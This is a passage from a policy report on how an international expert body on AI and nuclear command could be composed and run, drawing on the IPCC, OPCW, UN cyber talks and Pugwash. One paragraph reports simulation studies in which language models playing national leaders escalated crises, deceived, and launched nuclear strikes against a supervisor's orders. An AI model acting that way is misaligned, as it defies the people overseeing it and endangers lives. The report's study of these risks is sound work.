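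Governments chose a simpler design, with 40 individual members and no council above them. The United States still voted against appointing them. A council probably would not have given it a reason to stay involved, because it objected to the UN dealing with AI at all.

The size of such a council would matter a great deal in a body on nuclear command. In a council of 40, rewriting a finding would take a two-thirds majority of 27 votes, so the nine nuclear-armed states could not do it by themselves. But approving the final report would also take 27 votes, so 14 governments could block it, and the nine would need only five allies. In a council of 20, seven governments could block it, so the nine would need no allies. The experts would therefore need the right to publish after a fixed period, even without approval. Morse and colleagues partly provide for this by letting working groups release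 preliminary reports without waiting for the council.

### How the climate and biodiversity panels combine the two

The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, give governments a much larger role. Governments agree on what a report will cover and nominate authors. The authors assess the published research and write the chapters, and other experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Government delegates then meet to approve a short summary for policymakers, trying to reach consensus on every sentence. Authors attend and can object to wording that the evidence does not support. Delegates accept the long chapters as a whole, without rewriting them.

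This procedure has given climate science unusual political standing, because a government that approved a summary cannot easily claim later that its findings came from activists. But it is slow. According to Oweke, a full cycle takes six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES, and approving IPCC texts has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

Government approval can also remove content from a summary. In April 2014, delegates in Berlin cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. Some governments feared that negotiators would use the figures to assign obligations. The figures stayed in the longer documents, but few ministers read past the summary.

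Line-by-line approval by governments would do more harm in a body on nuclear command than it does in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Each government in the IPCC is one of 195 and usually argues about averages or groups of countries. The nine nuclear-armed governments would be editing descriptions of their own warning systems, and could always object that a sentence revealed too much. The IPCC's earlier steps, in which governments propose questions and comment on drafts, would transfer better.

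### The people who know, and what they may say

The members would need to cover at least six fields:

- nuclear operations, to explain how a warning travels from a sensor to a head of government and who can stop it
- early warning, to explain what satellites and radars detect and what commonly fools them
- machine learning, to predict how a trained model will behave on data unlike its training examples
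- human factors, the study of how people work with machines, to judge when an officer will question a screen
- cyber security, to assess how an intruder could alter the data or the model
- international law, to establish what states have already promised and what a promise of human control would require

At least one member should also understand conventional command networks. The Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces has five lines of effort, one of which is to integrate nuclear command. If conventional and nuclear networks share data, an error in a conventional network could reach the nuclear one.

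The first two fields are the hardest to fill, because most people who know them well are not allowed to talk about them. Retired officers are the obvious candidates because they no longer take orders and know details that rarely appear in documents, such as how a crew behaves on a night shift after several false alarms. But their duty of secrecy continues after they leave, and many former American officials have to submit their writing for review before they publish it. Their knowledge also becomes outdated. An officer who retired in 2015 may never have worked with a machine-learning model. American and British veterans speak in public far more often than Chinese or North Korean ones, so a panel that relied on volunteers would probably learn most about Western systems.

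Retired officers could help without revealing secrets by judging whether a hypothetical crisis is realistic or by drafting the questions a government should ask its own engineers.

Scientists at defence laboratories have more recent knowledge, and the OPCW has shown that they can serve on an independent board. The board's terms of reference list "defence and military organisations" among the sources of members. In January 2025 its members included Crister Åstot, a research director at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, according to the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*. An earlier member, Dr Govan, came from Britain's defence laboratory. When the UK government welcomed his appointment, it said he had been senior scientific adviser on the clean-up after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The rule Morse and colleagues proposed for their expert committee would have excluded both men.

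The OPCW manages the risk with confidentiality rules, a duty to tell the Director-General about anything that might affect a member's impartiality, and a dismissal procedure. An AI body could adopt all three, but its risk would be somewhat greater. Åstot and Govan worked on defence against a weapon that their countries have renounced, whereas a scientist from a nuclear weapons laboratory would be discussing a force that their own country still relies on.

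### Should AI researchers lead?

AI researchers are much easier to recruit, and some want to be more than technical advisers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors could rely on physics. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for a trained model. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its output, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to convince all experts. They conclude that the people who understand the models have to invent the verification tools and should help lead arms control.

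They support this with experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In the first study, all five models escalated, and a few runs of most models included violent or nuclear attacks. A later study of 12 newer models found cases of deception and of nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. These results are relevant to software that advises a commander but have little bearing on a model that sorts heat signals. The language models tested are also already old.

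Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory but write in a personal capacity, acknowledge serious objections to AI arms control. A state that discloses how its systems work may expose weaknesses to an enemy. The treaty against biological weapons still has no formal verification after decades of talks, partly because civilian laboratories do much of the same research, and military AI looks even harder to verify. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the danger more urgent. Urgency is a good reason to want arms control, but it does not make success more likely. They also concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and favour starting with confidence-building measures, which an expert body could support.

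Fujimoto and Benz make a convincing case for including AI researchers, and a reasonable one for having them lead, as long as they share the leadership. A machine-learning specialist could show that a model is unreliable, but would not know what else the crew using it could check it against. They themselves advise AI researchers to study how arms control experts think about deterrence and verification. A body could require one co-chair from AI and one from nuclear operations, much as the seismologists often paired a Western scientist with one from the Soviet bloc.

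### Regions, gender and nine awkward seats

The UN's AI panel has almost as many women as men because it had thousands of candidates to choose from. They applied from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the 40 members come from all five UN regions.

A nuclear body would have a much smaller pool of candidates, and in some fields almost all of them would be men. The US Navy, for example, did not open its submarines to women until 2010, so it has hardly any retired female submarine commanders. The appointing authority could find more women in law, human factors and machine learning. It would have to consider the 25 members as a group, because choosing the "best" candidate for each seat separately could easily produce a panel of retired Western men.

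Balance among the nuclear-armed states is more sensitive. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 40 members, ten of them citizens of these states. When the United Nations announced the 21 members of the panel on nuclear war, none worked for an institution in Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. That gap probably does little harm to research on soot and crops, but it would be a serious weakness in a study of warning systems.

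Reserving a seat for each of the nine nuclear-armed states would cause trouble. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons and could hardly accept a seat reserved for states that do. Many NPT members would object to a formal privilege for India and Pakistan, which built their weapons outside the treaty, and would object even more to one for North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Reserving nine of the 25 seats would also leave only 16 for the other 184 UN members.

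The founders could avoid most of this by defining seats by members' knowledge instead of their countries' legal status. They could ask for members familiar with the nuclear forces in each region that has them, with no more than two members of any nationality. The Secretary-General could then appoint an Indian, a Pakistani and an Israeli without saying anything about their countries' legal status. North Korea would probably send nobody. A foreign specialist could explain what outsiders know about its forces, but could not pass a warning to its government.

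### One disputed finding under different rules

In a hypothetical case, a panel of 24 reviews tests in which officers had to judge whether alarms from a trained model were real. The draft finding is that officers with less than five minutes do not reliably catch the model's false alarms. Eighteen members agree. Four think the tests were too artificial to support such a general finding. Two, both from nuclear-armed states, say crews in their countries would do better because they can check a separate radar display.

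If the panel needs consensus, any of the six members can block agreement, so the chair will look for wording they can all accept. A statement such as "time pressure may affect human oversight in some circumstances" is true but too vague to help anyone designing a warning centre.

If 18 of 24 members (75 per cent) supported a disputed sentence, a vote would keep it under either a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. But readers would see only the result, and a government that disliked it could point out that a quarter of the experts had voted against. If the panel recorded votes by name, members could expect their governments to check how they had voted. Regular voting might also encourage members to form blocs, as diplomats do.

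If the panel published dissents, the 18 would keep their sentence and the others would add two short notes. The four sceptics' note would show researchers what a better test should include, and the other would point to a possible remedy. But officials would quote the dissent and ignore the finding, and a government might press its citizen on the panel to write one. The panel could limit the abuse by requiring dissenters to sign their notes and cite evidence, and by refusing to delay publication for them.

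Existing AI panels are less clear than this about how many members agreed. The UN's AI panel reported by "broad consensus", and the earlier UN High-level Advisory Body on AI claimed a "majority consensus" in *Governing AI for Humanity*. Such wording is convenient for members, but in the invented case a reader would not learn from it that six of the 24 members had rejected the finding, or why.

Nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN advise the chair of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report's writers try to reach consensus and explain where experts disagree. If differences persist, they can note dissenting views in the text, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Morse and colleagues likewise wanted their experts to include every credible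 position. For findings about evidence, publishing dissent is the best of these rules because it keeps the majority's conclusion intact and lets readers judge the objections.

### Nine governments or all of them

Nine governments own every system the body would study, and only they can change them. If they met alone, they could warn one another confidentially about faults, without an audience to impress or a majority of other states urging them to disarm. Fujimoto and Benz trace arms control to the insight that war is not zero-sum, so enemies can both gain by limiting it. Washington and Moscow acted on this in bilateral talks for decades. One change to one country's warning software might do more for safety than a long report that all 193 UN members welcomed.

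A body made up of the nine nuclear-armed states would need all of them to consent, including North Korea, and any member could end it by leaving. It would also have little reason to tell anyone else what it learned.

States without nuclear weapons also have a stake, because smoke, fallout and food shortages would reach countries that had no part in a nuclear war. A body that answered to all UN members could ask questions that the nuclear-armed states would prefer to avoid, and it could draw on AI specialists from many more countries. Setting it up would need only a majority vote. States without nuclear weapons have also started useful work that the nuclear-armed states had neglected, as Sweden did when it proposed the seismologists' group. The main weakness of such a body is still access, since its members might spend ten years describing systems they had never seen.

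Supporters would still do better to begin with the universal body, since it could already assess published evidence on automation bias and model failure. It could be small, with 25 people writing reports for all 193 governments.

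## Civil society, companies and affected communities

A panel of 25 would leave out nearly everyone with a stake in its work, including AI companies, campaign groups and people already harmed by nuclear weapons. They could still take part without a seat, but governments often disagree about how much to involve them.

### Five levels of participation

Outsiders can watch meetings, submit written evidence, speak, review drafts, or sit as members. Each level gives more access than the last, but not always more influence. A campaigner who speaks briefly after governments have settled a text will probably change less than a specialist who finds an error in an early draft.

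The earlier bodies differ widely on this scale:

- The seismologists' group had no place for outsiders, since a scientist could join only as a government's expert.
- The Iraq inspectorates hired individual specialists but gave outside organisations no formal part.
- The North Korea panel took evidence from sources other than governments.
- The IAEA's safeguards advisers meet in private, so outsiders cannot even watch.
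- Groups of governmental experts are closed too, although a government may bring a scientist as an adviser.
- In the autonomous weapons talks, the Red Cross, academics and campaigners can speak.
- The OPCW's scientific board has independent scientists as members.
- The Secretary-General's disarmament board has scholars among its members and invites other specialists to speak.
- The ban treaty's scientific group includes members from universities and civil society.
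- The panel on nuclear war consists of independent scientists, who also heard campaigners at a consultation in April 2026.
- The UN's AI panel has academics and technology company employees as members.

Members of these panels sit as individuals, so a professor or campaigner with a seat does not represent an organisation. The IPCC's rounds of outside comment are the best model for reviewing drafts. An AI body would probably gain most from this outside review, because reviewers can correct a mistake before any government quotes it.

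### NPT meetings and the OPCW

Governments exclude outsiders from NPT meetings mainly by closing sessions to all of them. Groups that wanted to attend the 2026 review conference had to apply by 30 January, and the secretariat was due to answer within two weeks. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 NPT Review Conference*, a guide for campaigners, said the organisers expected to set aside one plenary meeting for presentations by these groups. The groups had to agree among themselves on who would speak.

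Under the draft rules of procedure in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), plenaries and main committees meet in public unless they decide otherwise, and all other meetings are private. Representatives of outside groups who attend may ask for the conference documents. In 2023 the chair of a working group proposed that every main committee also set aside time for presentations by these groups, but the parties did not adopt the proposal.

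Governments can easily close the meetings where they change a text. During the 2026 conference, campaigners followed a discussion of the draft final document until some governments asked to close the meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) could therefore report only on the first 14 paragraphs.

The OPCW individually vets groups that want to attend its annual conference. Each group has to show relevant work from the past 12 months and may send up to five people. Staff check only that applications are complete, and a committee of government delegates then decides. According to the OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties*, admitted groups can watch plenaries, hold side events and submit statements for publication. They share one hour of speaking time.

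Brenes Castro and Schieb (2024), in *Consultations on Engagement with Civil Society*, found that this committee had no consistent practice. The two ambassadors, from Costa Rica and Germany, reported that governments only sometimes gave reasons for their objections. The minutes did not always name the objectors, and groups were told only that they had been rejected. Some decisions came a week before the conference, too late for approved groups to get visas.

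In the OPCW's *Joint Statement Concerning Cooperation with Non-Governmental Organisations* (2023), 52 governments complained that a "very small minority" was blocking qualified groups. The White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation whose evidence appears in OPCW reports, blamed Russia and the Syrian government of the time for their exclusion. Other governments objected to groups too. According to CBW Events, Türkiye had objected to one of the groups and so suggested at the same conference that officials had made a mistake.

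After ten rounds of talks, the OPCW's members agreed only on a timetable, with decisions on which groups to approve due at least eight weeks before each conference. Two governments blocked the other proposals, which would have required governments that objected to a group to identify themselves to the others, and would have exempted approved groups from a full review every year.

### Vetoes in the cyber talks

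The UN's working group on cyber operations, which met from 2021 to 2025, argued from the start about access for outside groups. Its predecessor had kept most of them out of formal sessions. The dispute prevented delegates from adopting a programme of work at their organisational session (Mráz and Filipová 2026, *Regular Institutional Dialogue*). In April 2022 the chair proposed a compromise that let governments veto any applicant, with the option of giving reasons, but encouraged them to use the veto sparingly.

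Governments vetoed 32 of the 86 applicants for accreditation to the UN's 2021-2025 open-ended working group (OEWG), leaving 54 accredited, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. Those vetoed included Microsoft, the World Economic Forum and FIRST, a forum of teams that respond to computer incidents. FIRST's members had taken part individually in the UN's cyber expert groups since 2012.

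SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group* cites Alexandra Paulus, a researcher whose institute was among the 32 organisations excluded. She said Russia objected mostly to Western organisations, and Ukraine to organisations based in Russia or aligned with it. Once one side can exclude the other's institutes, both have a reason to do so.

When governments designed the permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, they generally agreed that outsiders should have "a voice, not a vote". Canada and Chile suggested settling disputed applications by majority vote as a last resort. Their proposal had the support of 41 states, according to interface's *Position Statement*, but the final rules left it out.

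Under the rule that governments adopted, which UNODA has published, organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council only have to tell the secretariat that they want to attend. Others have to apply, and an objection from a single government keeps an applicant out of plenaries and review conferences. The objecting government has to inform the chair but need not give a reason. The chair then consults for up to three months. After that, the applicant can be admitted only by consensus, so the objecting government can still block it. Accreditation lasts for the full five-year cycle.

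In the first round, in 2026, governments blocked 50 of 92 applicants (54 per cent), compared with 37 per cent in 2022. Russia alone objected to 43 of the 2026 applicants. These figures come from *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). Hakmeh and Kaspar both belong to blocked organisations, but EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* also reports that governments vetoed more than half of the applicants. A youth representative said that more than 60 faced objections.

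She spoke at a July session where 14 accredited organisations had asked for the floor and each had four minutes. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), they included FIRST, which was admitted this time, and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. The institute argued for binding treaties over voluntary norms, which is also Russia's position. Many of the Western institutes that might have disagreed were absent.

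Consultative status offers a way around the veto, but it is hard to get. A committee of governments granted 90 of the 463 applications it considered at one session, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation.

### A rule for an AI body

An AI body could avoid most of these disputes, which arise at meetings of governments. Scientists who serve in a personal capacity can invite anyone to a hearing, as long as the founding resolution does not give governments control over invitations.

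For meetings that governments attend, the climate treaty has a much better rule. A qualified organisation may attend unless at least a third of the parties present object (UNFCCC, *Admission of observers*, 2025). If all 193 UN members were present, excluding an organisation would take 65 objections, far more than the nine nuclear-armed states could raise alone.

The cyber negotiators worked by consensus, so any government could withhold agreement until it got a veto. The General Assembly could apply the climate rule to an AI body by majority vote. Governments also specified that the cyber rules set no precedent for other UN processes.

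### Pugwash

Some outsiders have done technical work without waiting for a UN mandate. In 1955, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to assess the danger of nuclear weapons together. The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash.

Participants spoke for themselves and met in private, so an American physicist could try out an argument on a Soviet colleague without either government having to defend it. The Soviet scientists needed official approval to attend, which made them less independent but gave them a better chance of reaching their leaders afterwards.

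At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to monitor a ban on underground tests. In December, Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea and offered to accept a few stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments could not settle their political dispute over how many on-site inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

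Pugwash also helped organise the July 2026 meeting that produced the Rome Declaration. The participants included AI workers concerned about how the technology is developing, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. An AI body could use private meetings like this one to try out a definition of human control before governments had to take a position on it. The body could not expect much evidence from them, because participants would not be free to show one another their countries' warning software.

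### The verification partnership

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification works more closely with governments. The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, launched it in December 2014. They wanted to find out how inspectors from several countries could check that a state had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. By 2024 the partnership had 30 member countries plus the European Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024).

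According to the European Leadership Network, the partners divided dismantlement into 14 steps and produced more than 40 reports and papers in the first phase, from 2015 to 2017. They concluded that multinational monitoring should be possible without exposing secrets, although IPNDV's *Phase I Summary Report* acknowledges that "tough challenges remain". Such monitoring depends heavily on devices called information barriers. In a typical design, an instrument measures the radiation from a closed container, a computer compares the reading with what is expected from a warhead, and the inspector sees only a yes or a no.

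The partners then tested their methods. NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Concludes* reports five exercises and demonstrations in the second phase, from 2018 to 2019. Specialists at Chalk River in Canada demonstrated ways to check whether weapons-grade material was present, and a group in Utrecht worked through the 14 steps in a tabletop exercise. France and Germany ran a practical dismantlement exercise at a German research centre in 2019 and another in 2022. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes how these two exercises brought policy and technical experts together. In the third phase, the partners applied their methods to an invented country, Ipinodvia, which first had to limit its arsenal to 500 warheads and then give them all up.

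Russia and China observed the first phase but did not take part in the second, according to the Arms Control Association. No disarmament treaty uses the results yet. But the partners did far more practical work than the UN's verification groups, and they did not need a General Assembly vote to start. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) reports that the partners were still meeting in 2025, when they identified the use of emerging technologies and an exercise on monitoring warhead transport as possible next subjects.

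An information barrier for AI is possible in principle. A state would load its warning model into a sealed computer, which would run it on test data that the state had not seen. Observers would learn only whether the model met an agreed standard. But they could not tell whether the warning centre was running the same model.

### Companies with something to sell

UN rules often put companies in the same category as campaigners and universities. The UN's cyber rules cover businesses, non-governmental organisations and academia together, and OPCW delegates used a similarly broad definition of civil society. An AI and nuclear body should treat companies separately because they know how their models behave after an update and what engineers test before delivery, but may also earn money from the systems under study. Advocacy groups should disclose their donors and aims, but they seldom sell equipment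 to armed forces.

More than 200 civil society and Indigenous groups have called for fossil fuel interests to be excluded from the UN climate negotiations, according to Environmental Health News' *UN climate talks face growing backlash over corporate influence and stalled action*. A body on AI and nuclear risk would lose too much knowledge if it banned companies completely. It could manage most conflicts of interest with narrower rules.

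Members should first have to publish a list of their employers, shareholdings, consulting fees and research grants from the past three years, and update it annually. The UN's AI panel left such declarations out of its first report, and critics soon questioned the panel's independence. A secrecy agreement may prevent an engineer who does military work from revealing that an employer has a nuclear command contract. Someone who cannot disclose such a contract should not be a member, though the body could consult that person as a witness.

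Disclosure alone would not stop a member from protecting an employer, so the body would also need a recusal rule requiring members to step aside from decisions in which they have an interest. For example, a member whose company sells software that combines satellite and radar data would not draft, review or vote on findings about such software. The member could answer factual questions in writing, and the report would record the recusal. A small committee from outside the panel should decide who steps aside, rather than the chair, who has to keep working with all the members. An employee of a large AI developer who had to step aside from most chapters would be more useful as a witness than as a member.

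Companies could contribute most of their knowledge through a separate consultation channel. The OPCW has a joint committee with the International Council of Chemical Associations and a Chemical Industry Coordination Group, as Brenes Castro and Schieb note. An AI body could put the same questions to several competitors each year and publish their answers with trade secrets removed. Asking competitors would help because a company that plays down a weakness in its own model may be willing to describe the same weakness in a rival's. UNIDIR's planned consultations with industry could help identify whom to ask. Companies should receive draft chapters at the same time as universities and campaigners, so that they don't get an early chance to change the text.

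### Survivors and young people

Jiro Hamasumi, an 80-year-old survivor of the Hiroshima bombing, travelled to the United States in spring 2026 to address the NPT conference. He is secretary-general of Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. When the conference failed, he called the result "simply regrettable", according to Adnkronos' *Hidankyo Regrets as Nuke Nonproliferation Talks Fail* (2026).

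Most survivors cannsay whether a neural network will mistake sunlight for a missile, so they could contribute less to a study of warning software than to a study of the effects of nuclear war. But many people from affected communities know how governments behave after causing harm. Those who lived near test sites have spent decades trying to learn what doses of radiation they received. They could help a panel decide which records a state should keep after a false alarm and how soon it should tell the public. They also have a claim to speak regardless of their technical knowledge, because a failure in nuclear command could make others suffer as they did.

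A single speech makes poor use of that experience. In 2011, the OPCW's members set up a support network for victims of chemical weapons, and Brenes Castro and Schieb suggested that the OPCW strengthen it by linking doctors, scientists and others. A nuclear body could work with a similar network over several years. It should start soon, because anyone who was alive in Hiroshima in August 1945 is now over 80.

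Young people have already helped shape the debate through the Youth4Disarmament forum, where specialists helped them refine their recommendations, according to UNODA's *United Nations Youth4Disarmament Forum hosts Expert Panel* (2025). At the cyber session in July 2026, the youth representative asked for the mechanism's sponsorship and training to include a dedicated track for children and young people. She cited a UNIDIR fellowship for women that places young technical experts in national delegations.

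Many people early in their careers build or test current AI models, which few senior arms control officials have done. This gives the body a practical reason to include them, and it would do better to recruit them for those skills than to reserve one seat for "youth".

### Who can afford to attend

Many groups cannot afford to attend even if no government objects. In February 2024 the OPCW surveyed civil society and received 50 replies, 40 per cent of them from the UN's Western group, 36 per cent from Asia, 24 per cent from Africa and none from Eastern Europe or Latin America. The sample was not representative, but the ambassadors also found some regions almost absent from the conferences. Roul and Sharma (2025), in *NGO Statement on Improving Interactions between Civil Society and the OPCW*, called for dedicated funds because many organisations still struggled to pay for the trip.

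Poorer governments also lose out when experts stay away from UN meetings. Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that wealthy governments can consult their own companies and pay for research, while others depend more on the expertise they find at these meetings.

Bringing 20 people to two week-long meetings a year might cost $160,000, at $4,000 a trip. The body should choose the travellers itself and pay for them from a common fund, because donors could favour groups they already support. It could also hold hearings in other regions. The ambassadors suggested that the OPCW invite local groups to the workshops it already runs around the world, which would save them the journey to The Hague. Webcasts and written submissions cost even less, but people who take part only this way miss the informal conversations in which delegates often explain what they would accept.

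### Open and closed sessions

Officials from nuclear-armed states could object that they cannot discuss warning systems in front of campaigners who want to abolish their weapons. An unguarded remark might appear in a press release, and an adversary could piece together sensitive information from several harmless-looking details. On this view, openness is not worth losing the participation of the nine governments that own the systems.

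The concern about secrets is reasonable, but there is less evidence that openness drives governments away. Most nuclear-armed states attend the autonomous weapons talks, where campaigners speak. The United States, Britain and France signed the 2023 protest against the exclusion of civil society groups from the OPCW, although the US administration has since changed. Governments can also endanger secrets. The worst reported breach at the earlier bodies was American eavesdropping through UNSCOM's equipment.

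A body can also combine open and closed sessions. In the Global Mechanism, governments can veto an organisation's attendance at plenaries and review conferences but not at the informal thematic groups. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) stresses this difference, but its signatories wanted access to the plenaries too, because outside advice has less effect once governments have negotiated a text.

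Opening the technical groups makes sense in cyber security, where much of the expertise is in private hands. A nuclear body would need to arrange its sessions differently, because governments hold the most sensitive technical knowledge about nuclear command. The panel could hold public hearings on automation bias and test methods and invite outside comments on its drafts, but incident reports would go only to the confidential chamber.

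Governments might still try to move embarrassing subjects into closed sessions. To discourage this, the founding text could make meetings open by default and require a published reason for each closure. A government could still discuss a satellite fault in private, but it would have to explain publicly why a hearing on published research should be closed.
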